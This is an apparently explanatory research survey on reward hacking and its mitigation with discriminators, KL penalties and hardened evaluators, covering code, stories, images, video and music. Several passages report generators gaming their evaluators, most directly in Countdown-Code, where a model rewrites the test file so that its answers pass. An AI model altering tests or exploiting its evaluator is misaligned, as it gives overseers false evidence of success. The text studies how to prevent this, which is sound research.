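| Countdown-Code | Another model's solutions to arithmetic puzzles | Solution passes a test file that the generator can alter | Solution and test file | True accuracy 20% to 60% |

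### Bug fixes and stories

In bug fixing, training on the tests alone gave about the same accuracy as VARL, but the resulting generator usually rewrote the whole program, despite being prompted not to. VARL's edits were about as small as human ones. In one example, the buggy program stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing and used the wrong symbol for powers. VARL corrected both errors and left the rest alone. The generator trained on tests alone wrote a new program, which was also wrong.

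Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the human fixes token by token, kept edits small but did little to improve accuracy. Training on the discriminator's reward alone had the same result. The discriminator could therefore recognise whether a fix was of human size, but not whether it worked. Size is an easy feature to learn because the discriminator receives the faulty program along with the fix. The experiment did not measure less obvious qualities, such as whether programmers found the code readable.

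For story writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged each generated story against a human one during training, and GPT-5.5 made the final comparisons with different instructions. Training on the judge's preferences alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL but changed the writing much more. Over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The mix of stories from VARL stayed closer to the human one.

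It is unclear whether the ominous stories count as reward hacking, since GPT-5.5 also rated them favourably and no human readers judged them. The measure of human likeness also favours VARL, because it compares 15 features of the stories, including tone and wordiness, and the descriptions given to VARL's discriminator covered both.

### A test file that the generator can rewrite

Countdown-Code, which Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues released in 2026, is designed to make reward hacking easy. The generator has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with 54/2 + 29. It receives an empty solution file and a test file, and must return both. The training reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned test, so the generator can earn it by rewriting the test. The true reward uses the original test.

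Without a discriminator, the generator soon stopped solving puzzles and rewrote the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy to 60%, almost as high as training on the original test. Hacking increased briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to classify them as generated, which reduced their reward.

This explanation is incomplete, because 10% of the reference solutions also contained hacks. If only 1% of the generator's passing answers were hacks, an ideal discriminator would give hacks a D of 0.91 and honest solutions a D of 0.48, which would encourage more hacking. A generator that matched the reference perfectly would hack in 10% of its passing answers. A support constraint like behaviour-supported regularisation might also permit the hacks, since they occur in the data.

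Hacking may have stayed so low because, after the early fall, the generator produced too few hacks to learn from. Another possible reason is that the discriminator's replay buffer still contained many earlier hacks, which would have kept D low for new ones. The reference hacks may also have looked different from the generator's. Damani and colleagues did not test these explanations, so it is unclear whether hacking would stay low in a longer run.

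### Was the KL penalty too weak?

Damani and colleagues also tried to prevent hacking with a KL penalty relative to the supervised fine-tuned model. The hacking rate stayed above 96% with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 1% for VARL. VARL also had a KL penalty of 0.001 in this comparison, but its main Countdown-Code run had none and still showed very little hacking, so the KL term does not explain the difference.

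A hacked answer can be close to the reference model token by token. Most of the answer is text copied from the prompt, and the generator may need to change only a few tokens, for example to make the test always return "true". After the first changed token, the reference model may predict the rest well. Suppose the generator always starts such a change, the reference model starts one in 10% of its answers, and the two otherwise behave identically. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3 nats, however long the answer is.

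Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty fails because it applies to individual tokens, whereas the discriminator scores whole answers. But the token penalties add up to the KL divergence over whole answers, so this can't be the full explanation. The size of the penalty matters too. With β at 0.01, a divergence of 2.3 nats lowers the reward by 0.023, while a successful hack raises it by 1. If the reference data has the same 10% share of hacks, an ideal discriminator scores each hack at D = 0.09, which removes 91% of its reward.

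Supervised fine-tuning produced little hacking, so the reference model probably hacked less than 10% of the time. If it hacked one time in 1,000, the KL penalty for hacking every time would be only 0.07 at the highest β tested, 0.01. For the KL penalty to deduct as much as the discriminator, β would have to be between about 0.13 and 0.4, or 13 to 40 times that value. The experiment therefore shows that weak KL penalties fail on this task, but not that strong ones would.

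Even with a stronger KL penalty, the optimal generator would produce hacks and honest solutions to any given puzzle in the same ratio as the reference model, because both earn the same training reward. If the reference model can't solve a puzzle, hacks are the only answers that pass, so the penalty can reduce hacking only by making failure more likely. In the story task, raising β kept the writing somewhat more human but limited the gain in win rate, and even the strongest setting left the stories less human-like than VARL's.

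VARL also had an advantage unrelated to its reward formula, because its discriminator received reference solutions throughout reinforcement learning, whereas the KL runs used them only in the earlier fine-tuning. A fairer baseline would have kept training on the reference solutions, as in the forward KL penalty for video generators described earlier.

The result also depends on the feature map, as we saw earlier with the discriminator that relied on story length. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it needs no feature map.

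### Comparing internal representations

In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a penalty should compare a model's internal representations rather than its token probabilities. They give the example of "Hi there", which is one letter away from "Hit there" but closer in meaning to "Good morning to you". Their method, GANPO, works alongside methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested it with DPO and with SimPO, a similar method that doesn't use a reference model.

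GANPO runs the generator and a frozen reference model on the same pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and records each model's last-layer activations. These activations have no known probability density, so GANPO compares them with discriminators. One discriminator learns to score the reference model's activations for the preferred answer highest, the generator's activations for that answer second, and the reference model's activations for the rejected answer lowest. A second discriminator does the equivalent for rejected answers. The generator's training loss includes a penalty for differences that the discriminators detect.

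GANPO trains on answers from a fixed dataset, not on text the generator produces during training. It therefore directly limits how the generator represents other models' text, and only indirectly affects what the generator writes. A discriminator trained on the generator's own answers, like VARL's, can detect a new form of hacking when it appears, but GANPO's discriminators receive no examples of it.

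AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates with and without an adjustment for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

| Generator | Training method | Win rate, without and with GANPO | Length-adjusted win rate, without and with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | DPO | 22.8%, 24.2% | 27.8%, 29.7% |
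| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | SimPO | 30.7%, 31.4% | 36.0%, 36.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | DPO | 33.9%, 35.2% | 32.3%, 33.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | SimPO | 44.1%, 46.1% | 48.3%, 50.5% |

The gains range from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and no single gain is convincing. The improvement in all four comparisons is better evidence of a small benefit. That benefit depended on the discriminator's design. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their small transformer with a simpler network or a fixed squared distance, the length-adjusted win rate was slightly below that of DPO alone.

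GANPO helped more at higher temperatures, which make a model's answers more random. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, DPO's accuracy at following precise formatting instructions fell by nearly 20%, while GANPO's fell less.

Another experiment tested whether a discriminator could score answers sampled at high temperatures more accurately than a reward model trained on the same preference data. At a temperature of 1.5, the discriminator's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a stronger reward model, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary reward model. At a temperature of 2, the correlations were 0.52 for the discriminator and −0.50 for the ordinary one. Text sampled at these temperatures is often garbled, so the discriminator may have done well just by distinguishing fluent text from nonsense. That ability is useful in a penalty, but these results don't show that the discriminator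 can choose the better of two fluent answers.

GANPO added 4% to 5% to the training time of DPO and 34% to 50% to that of SimPO, which is normally faster than DPO because it doesn't run a reference model.

### Discriminators that replace the evaluator

Some methods use the discriminator's output as the whole task reward, so the generator learns to imitate the reference answers and has no separate incentive to improve on them. These methods are meant for tasks that lack an evaluator, rather than for correcting the errors of an existing one, but they also show how reliable a discriminator remains when a generator is optimised against it.

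An early example is reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* as a way to avoid collecting human ratings. GPT-2 trained this way wrote positive film reviews for eight of ten prompts, but its answers to factual questions made less sense than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues also tried a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 30 prompts, and call their findings preliminary.

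Chi and colleagues used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose owner releases its answers but not its token probabilities, a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to each prompt above the small model's. When GPT-4o graded the answers, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. A model with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1 with GAD, compared with 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-5-Chat answers. In almost all human comparisons, GAD won over 50% of the time and lost less than 30%. But Chi and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which may exaggerate both the scores and the method's reliability.

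They also trained a discriminator on the answers of a fine-tuned model, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the generator was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. This is direct evidence for the earlier point that the discriminator has to keep training.

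However, continual updates make the reward less stable. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) took half of each discriminator batch from earlier versions of the generator. Suppose GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current generator does the reverse. An ideal discriminator's logit is then 2.77 higher for A than for B. If earlier generators gave each answer half the time, including them reduces the difference to 2.01, so the reward depends less on the generator's latest change.

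Ma and colleagues prove that old answers make the estimated reward more accurate if they reduce its variance by more than the squared bias they add. In their experiments, average scores were 1 to 2 percentage points higher than with GAD, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that uses one language model as both generator and discriminator. The discriminator receives an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The table compares RARO's accuracy with that of the best alternative that also works without an automatic check, and with that of ordinary reinforcement learning that uses one.

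| Task | Model size | Best alternative without a check | RARO | Training with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics problems | 3 billion | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

On arithmetic puzzles, whose answers are easy to verify, RARO came within 3.3 points of training with an answer check. On mathematics problems, which can be as hard to check as to solve, the gap was between 6.7 and 9.6 points. In poetry, where no such check exists, GPT-5 preferred poems from the largest RARO model to the experts' poems 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative method.

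These results contrast with VARL's bug-fixing experiment, where the discriminator's reward alone did not improve accuracy. RARO's discriminator probably does better because it can work through an answer step by step and compare it with a correct one. When Cai and colleagues removed this reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. Removing the replay buffer lowered accuracy to 35.4%. A discriminator can therefore improve accuracy if it can recognise correct answers, but a reliable check still works better where one exists.

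### Making the evaluator harder to exploit

Developers can also reduce reward hacking by correcting the evaluator's errors before training the generator. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on altered answers. Some alterations were spelling errors or unrelated sentences. Others were token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradient to raise its score. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss whenever an altered answer scored higher than the original. They also added small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each token and trained it to rank answers correctly despite them.

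To test the hardened reward model, they edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps, trying to make them score higher than the preferred ones. Attacks with spelling errors and similar changes succeeded 93% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 63% against the hardened one. For token swaps chosen with the gradient, the rate fell from 95% to 65%. Swaps suggested by another language model read more naturally, and for these the rate fell only from 99% to 97%.

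They then trained generators against both kinds of reward model, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. At the same β, generators trained with hardened reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token from the starting model, and stronger hardening reduced it further. This makes sense if ordinary reward models overrate some unusual answers and hardening corrects this, because the generator then gains less reward by moving towards them. Lower divergence alone doesn't show this, because a reward model that barely distinguished good answers from bad would also cause little drift.

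Comparisons of the finished generators provide better evidence. With β at 0.01, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the generator trained with the moderately hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With β at 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are small but statistically significant. The most strongly hardened reward model fitted held-out human preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, yet its generators also beat those trained with the ordinary one. This is further evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide to how well an evaluator withstands optimisation.

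Tamber and colleagues did not compare hardening with a discriminator penalty, and a developer could use both. Hardening takes place before the generator trains, so it covers only the kinds of error that developers think to include. A discriminator that trains alongside the generator can also respond to unexpected errors once they appear.

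## Experiments on images, video and music

Laidlaw and colleagues could measure the true reward in their simulations, but no program can compute how good a picture, a video or a chord progression really is. Researchers who optimise generators of images, video or music therefore rely on human ratings, automatic metrics not used in training, and measures of how varied the outputs are.

### Judging success without a true reward

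Human ratings come closest to measuring the true objective. Raters usually see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, which shows which they prefer but not by how much. These comparisons can't reveal a loss of variety, because a rater who sees one good portrait can't tell that the generator gives everyone the same face. Ratings are also expensive, so the studies described here used only about a dozen raters. Raters may also share the evaluator's weaknesses, since many evaluators were trained on similar human choices.

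Metrics not used in training are easy to compute, but they often share the evaluator's errors. HPS and PickScore, two popular models that predict which pictures people prefer, are both versions of CLIP, a network that compares pictures with captions, so a picture that one wrongly scores highly may well get a high score from the other. Some metrics improve as outputs get worse. For example, a video in which nothing moves scores nearly perfectly on consistency between frames.

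A common measure of variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a sample contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of N outputs, divided by N. If the eigenvalues of this table are λ₁ to λ_N, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Identical outputs score 1, and N outputs with nothing in common score N. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75. Random noise would also score highly, so the score is hard to interpret without a measure of quality. It also depends on the network used to measure similarity.

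### How image generators exploit their rewards

Hong and colleagues trained image generators with reinforcement learning and found the lurid colours and warped objects described in the first section. Each kind of evaluator they tested led to its own form of reward hacking.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What the generator learned to make |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | A picture that people would probably like | Vivid, over-saturated scenes that match the prompt less well |
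| Grounding DINO | An object detector finds the objects in the prompt | Simple scenes centred on those objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | A language model that can see pictures judges that the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |

Training mostly improved metrics similar to the reward. For example, the generators trained with Grounding DINO and ORM got worse on metrics of visual appeal. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier progress, but the colours remained unnatural.

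Combining evaluators can't correct an error that they all make. In the earlier test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and ORM did so in 149. An object detector can still find a tennis racket that is bent, so its score may not change. A popular aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture in 118 pairs.

Whether hacking made the generator worse depended on how good it was at the start. GPT-4o graded the pictures for realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on HPS raised the realism score of the one-billion-parameter generator from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47.

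As a remedy, Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each picture contained unrealistic flaws, and used about 200 labelled pictures to optimise the wording of the question. This evaluator ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Adding it to HPS raised the larger generator's realism to 0.66 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58. Like the hardened reward models of the previous section, the evaluator covers only the kinds of flaw that the researchers thought to include.

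### Training the reward model on reference images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn the reward model into a discriminator. They noticed that reward models give many high-quality pictures low scores. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore as the reward and compares its average scores for generated and reference pictures. If the generated pictures score higher, the researchers treat this as a sign of hacking and update the last two layers of PickScore's image network with the standard discriminator loss, using the reference pictures as the real examples.

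The method needs no separate penalty or regularisation strength, because the reward itself decreases when a picture has features found only in generated pictures. However, the network that minimises this loss depends only on the density ratio, not on what people prefer, so too many updates could erase the preferences PickScore originally learned.

Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Adv-GRPO and with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to image generators without a discriminator. Flow-GRPO raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78. But raters judged Adv-GRPO's pictures higher in quality in 70% of comparisons. Because the two scores were nearly equal, slower optimisation alone can't explain why the discriminator helped.

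Adv-GRPO didn't remove reward hacking entirely. Raters preferred its pictures to the original Stable Diffusion 3's for aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but image quality, which covers distortions and other flaws, got worse.

A second experiment rewarded pictures for containing legible text, as judged by text-recognition software. Raters preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures to Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics 85.3% of the time, with equal text accuracy. This result provides little evidence about discriminators, because the experiment didn't use one. The researchers couldn't train the text-recognition reward adversarially, so they added a reward for similarity to a reference picture, measured with CLIP.

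In a third version, a discriminator provided the whole reward. To build it, Mao and colleagues froze DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and trained a small classifier on its features to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. When judging aesthetics, raters preferred the new model's pictures to the original model's 72.4% of the time. Two metrics not used in training also improved. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and a score for showing the right objects rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

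All of these experiments used reference pictures made by another generator, Qwen-Image, so part of the improvement may come from copying Qwen-Image. But the DINOv2 version beat supervised fine-tuning in over 70% of comparisons for both quality and aesthetics. If the fine-tuning used the same pictures, having those pictures doesn't explain the whole gain.

The precision of the win rates is unclear because the main text describes 12,000 judgements by 12 experts, but the appendix describes only 300 judgements. If the 300 cover all ten comparisons, each win rate rests on about 30 judgements and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

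### Whether a KL penalty prevents hacking or delays it

Mao and colleagues also ran Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, which reached a PickScore of 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80. With the penalty, Flow-GRPO achieved only 13% of Adv-GRPO's gain in PickScore and two-thirds of its gain in text accuracy. They conclude that a large penalty restricts training while a small one fails to prevent hacking. But they report only one result per reward and illustrate it with sample pictures rather than human ratings. A better-tuned KL penalty might have done better.

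Tuning takes a lot of computation, though, and the results don't transfer between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a KL weight of 10 worked well for one version of Stable Diffusion but made an older, smaller version break down. The older version worked best with a weight of 0.1. Testing each value took 32 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

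In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) raise a more basic objection, concluding that a KL penalty mainly changes how long reward hacking takes to appear. They compared runs with and without the penalty once both had reached a similar reward, rather than after the same number of steps. The penalty had slowed the rise in reward, but the hacking looked much the same. Generators trained on human-preference scores fell back on a few styles and colours, and those trained on automatic checks left out backgrounds.

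Liang and colleagues report this finding without measurements, but it agrees with the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It also fits the mathematics. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two pictures are equally likely under the reference, the optimal generator under a KL penalty favours the one with the higher score, even if that picture is worse.

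Delaying reward hacking can still be useful, because with a strong enough penalty, training settles before the generator reaches the rewards at which hacking becomes obvious. In *PRDP* (2024), the prompts were the names of 45 animals, and the evaluator scored pictures for attractiveness without access to the prompt. A generator trained without a KL penalty made similar pictures for every animal, while one trained with the penalty still made the right animals. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

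Comparing methods at equal reward is the best way to tell whether they prevent reward hacking or only delay it. *iADD* (2026) does this by measuring diversity at a fixed reward, and reward at a fixed diversity. The KL penalty made training more robust to hacking, but the results were worse than those of the paper's own method without KL.

Liang and colleagues also tried adding a second reward, HPS. A generator trained only to show the right objects left out the background, and adding HPS restored richer scenes. Reward hacking returned with long enough training, so they still recommend stopping early.

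### A penalty based on real data, without a discriminator

Ye and colleagues' data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) replaces the usual KL penalty with a forward KL computed on real data. In image and video generators that work by removing noise, this penalty closely matches the ordinary training loss. The developer adds noise to a real video and penalises the generator for errors in predicting how to remove it. Reinforcement learning and ordinary training therefore run together, with no discriminator to keep in balance.

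Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, report that the tests of DDRL took a million hours of processor time and included 10,000 human evaluations. They say the method stops the generator from losing kinds of output that occur in the data.

Forward KL is good at this but weak at excluding new kinds of output. Suppose an evaluator overrates some kind of rubbish by 2 points, and the data contains none of it. A generator that produces rubbish with probability q and otherwise copies the data gains 2q in reward and has a forward KL of −log(1 − q). With a penalty weight of 1, the generator scores best at q = 1/2, when half of its output is rubbish. Reverse KL from the data would rule the rubbish out.

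### Videos that look real but are bad

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar data-based loss on a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Its evaluator scores the generator's compressed, partly noisy representation of a video, so the video does not have to be decoded. With this evaluator frozen and no other constraint, videos blurred within 15 training steps and collapsed by step 100. Adding the ordinary training loss on real videos slowed the decline but did not stop it.

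| Training step | Reward | Videos with movement | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 28% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The last column measures how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame. This score improved because more and more videos were nearly still.

One remedy is to keep training the evaluator to tell real videos from generated ones. Su and colleagues object that such a discriminator learns to judge realism rather than quality. It can rely on traces of the generator that no viewer would notice, and its reward then pushes the generator towards anything that looks real, including dull or shaky footage. Their method, CoRe, therefore adds a third class of examples, real videos labelled as poor.

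Let ℓ be the reward model's score, x⁺ a good real video, x⁻ a poor real one and x̂ a generated one. The reward model minimises

E[softplus(ℓ(x̂) − ℓ(x⁺))] + w · E[softplus(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺))]

where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) and w = 0.5. The first term is small when good real videos score above generated ones, and the second when they score above poor real ones. Suppose both real videos score 1 and the generated one scores −1. An ordinary discriminator has then done its job, and the first term is only 0.13. But the second term adds 0.35, and lowering the poor video's score to −1 would reduce that to 0.06. The second term also continues to teach the model about quality once generated videos have become hard to distinguish from real ones.

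The reward model takes about ten training steps for each step of the generator. The generator's loss includes three terms:

- a penalty when its video scores below the good real video for the same prompt, which falls to zero once the scores are equal
- a penalty for differences between the two videos in the features that the reward model uses
- the ordinary training loss on real videos.

On VBench, a set of automatic video metrics, the total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92, the highest of the methods compared. On the newer VBench-2.0, it rose from 56.3 to 58.0. Su and colleagues report no human ratings. This is a serious gap because their own results show how misleading automatic metrics can be.

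Updating the reward model was not enough to prevent hacking. In runs that gave the generator a fixed target score, the share of videos with movement first rose above 80%, then fell below 20%. These runs seem to have used the same reward-model loss as CoRe, in which case the class of poor videos didn't prevent the collapse either. Changing the generator's target did help. In a controlled comparison from the same starting point, 57% of videos had movement with the fixed target, and 69% when the generator only had to match the real video's score. Matching features raised this to between 82% and 85%. Su and colleagues did not test CoRe without the poor videos, so the effect of including them is unknown.

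Even the overall gain is uncertain. In the main comparison of training methods, CoRe averages 84.1 over six quality metrics, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But the detailed results in the appendix, for what appear to be the same runs, average 81.0 for CoRe and 81.4 for the original generator. In both sets of results, CoRe produced more movement and lower imaging quality than the original generator.

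### Playing chords to a live melody

The most complete study of a discriminator penalty in the arts concerns musical accompaniment. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a generator to play chords while someone else plays a melody. At every sixteenth note it has to choose a chord before hearing the melody note that will sound with it. If x is the melody and y the chords, the generator's probability for a whole accompaniment is

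π(y|x) = Π π(y_t | x_<t, y_<t)

so each chord depends only on what both players have already played.

The researchers first trained the generator to predict the chords in about 20,000 pop and folk songs. Finished songs contain few mistakes or recoveries, so the generator's errors build up in live playing, as they do in behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on its own mistakes, but it requires a reward.

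The coherence reward came from several networks trained on real songs. Some measured how closely a chord sequence matched a melody. Others estimated the probability that the two came from the same song rather than from two songs paired at random. Hand-written rules penalised invalid output, long silences, stopping early, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

With these rewards alone, the generator learned to cycle through a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. Each accompaniment was harmonious, but they all sounded alike. The rule against repetition didn't prevent this, since alternating between two chords doesn't break it.

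### The discriminator and its two-phase schedule

Generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that compares the generator's chord sequences with those in real songs. Its reward is −log(1 − D), and the total reward is

coherence + rules + discriminator

with equal weights. The discriminator sees only the chords, so it judges whether a progression is natural, while the coherence reward judges whether it suits the melody. Training also included a bonus for randomness in the generator's choices, known as an entropy term, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The reference for the KL penalty was a model that could see the whole melody in advance.

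The discriminator's updates follow a schedule with two phases.

1. For the first 200 updates of the generator, the discriminator trains once for every five generator updates.
2. For the remaining 800, it trains only when its average reward to the generator over the last three updates exceeds 1.

An average reward of 1 corresponds to a discriminator output, D, of about 0.63. An ideal discriminator facing a perfect imitation would output 0.5, for a reward of 0.69. In the second phase, the discriminator therefore trains only when it mistakes the generator's chords for real ones more often than it should. It trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 in the second. Training the discriminator less often keeps the reward steady for long periods, so the generator has time to learn from it.

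The schedule also limits the size of the penalty. When a typical progression scores about 1, an obviously artificial one scores about 0, so the generator loses roughly one point by playing repetitive chords.

### Harmony and variety

The researchers measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the current chord, and variety with the Vendi score. They tested the generators on new songs from the training collections and on Wikifonia, a collection not used in training. ReaLchords is an earlier system trained with the coherence reward and rules but no discriminator.

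| System | Harmony, new songs | Variety, new songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Variety, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the discriminator, so comparing them shows its effect. The discriminator restored 82% of the missing variety on new songs and all of it on Wikifonia. Over three training runs, variety on new songs averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The gain in harmony, from 0.477 to 0.497, is much less certain because it was only about one standard deviation. The discriminator had a similar effect when GRPO replaced the original training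 algorithm, raising variety from 16.9 to 26.6.

Variety alone isn't enough to judge a generator's chords. On Wikifonia, the supervised generator's chords were more varied than the originals but often didn't fit the melody. The harmony measure can also mislead, because a chord with many notes is more likely to contain the melody note. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that GAPT's chords had slightly fewer notes than the originals. Their variety score is less independent of the reward, because it measures similarity with a network that also supplied part of the coherence reward.

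Wu and colleagues also tested the generators with a simulated partner that adapted its melody to the chords. The discriminator raised harmony from 0.54 to 0.65 and variety from 5.7 to 12.9. The supervised generator did even better in this test, with the same harmony and a variety of 18.1. They attribute this to the partner, which had learned to accommodate the chords and so reduced the need to recover from errors.

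Doubling the discriminator's weight in the reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing variety. Giving it the melody as well as the chords as input lowered both harmony and variety, possibly because it could then memorise particular songs.

Removing the hand-written rules had a worse effect. The generator began to produce sequences that broke the format for writing chords, and these still earned high rewards. Real songs never contain such sequences, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected them. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output solved most of the problem. Even with a discriminator, a simple rule was necessary to exclude outputs that a program could easily recognise as wrong.

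The study is weaker evidence against KL penalties. Wu and colleagues conclude that KL is insufficient in this setting, and variety did collapse in runs that included a KL penalty. But they report no runs with a KL weight above 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more variety.

### Twelve musicians

Finally, 12 experienced musicians played a keyboard with three of the systems: the supervised generator, ReaLchords and GAPT. They didn't know which was which, and the order varied. With each system they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching for the upcoming chords. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had.

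GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control, but not for how well the harmony matched. In the recordings, harmony was also nearly the same, at 0.467 for GAPT and 0.462 for ReaLchords, but GAPT's variety was higher, at 11.8 against 9.8. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

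These ratings can't show how much the discriminator contributed. ReaLchords also lacked the entropy term and had trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections, and the musicians never played with the version of GAPT that differed only in the discriminator. In simulations, that version scored about the same as ReaLchords for variety, which suggests that the other differences had little effect on variety. Those differences may have had more effect on how quickly the system seemed to adapt, which the musicians rated but the Vendi score doesn't measure.

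## What staying near the data costs in exploration

Exploration means trying outputs that are rare or absent in the reference distribution, some of which may be better than anything in it. A penalty for leaving the reference can rule out good outputs, slow learning, and prevent the unusual outputs that would have shown developers where the evaluator is wrong. In the pandemic simulation described earlier, the best penalised policy achieved only 21% of the available improvement. In the earlier molecule example, with 128 proposals per run, a source critic lowered the score of the best water-repelling molecule.

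### The price of a novel output

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal generator multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and normalises. Suppose the reference gives one output a probability close to 1 and another a probability of one in a billion. The optimal generator produces them equally often only if the rare output's reward is higher by β · log(10⁹), or about 20.7β. If the rare output were a thousand times rarer, the required difference would grow by only about 6.9β.

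Other constraints affect novel outputs very differently. The table shows how much higher the evaluator must score the novel output than the near-certain one for the generator to produce both equally often once training converges. It assumes ideal discriminators, and "weight" means the regularisation strength.

| Constraint | Reference probability of one in a billion | Absent from the reference |
|---|---|---|
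| KL penalty, or weighted sum with the logit of D | 20.7 × weight | No score is high enough |
| Chi-squared penalty | About a billion × weight | No score is high enough |
| Weighted sum with D | 0.67 × weight | 0.67 × weight |
| Product with D | About 330 million times the score | No score is high enough |
| Source critic with a slope of at most 1 | At most the weight × distance | At most the weight × distance |
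| Support constraint with a higher cut-off | No score is high enough | No score is high enough |

An ideal discriminator D assigns a score of zero to any output absent from the data. If the reward is the product of D's score and the evaluator's, a correct solution of a kind nobody has written before therefore gets no more reward than a wrong one. A weighted sum of the two scores penalises novel outputs much less, including those that the evaluator overrates.

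The KL penalty for moving to a rare correct answer can look small next to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the only correct answer has a reference probability of one in a billion, then with a β of 0.01 the penalty for always giving that answer is about 0.2. The optimal generator then gives it almost every time. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.1, and the optimal generator gives the correct answer only about 22 times in a million.

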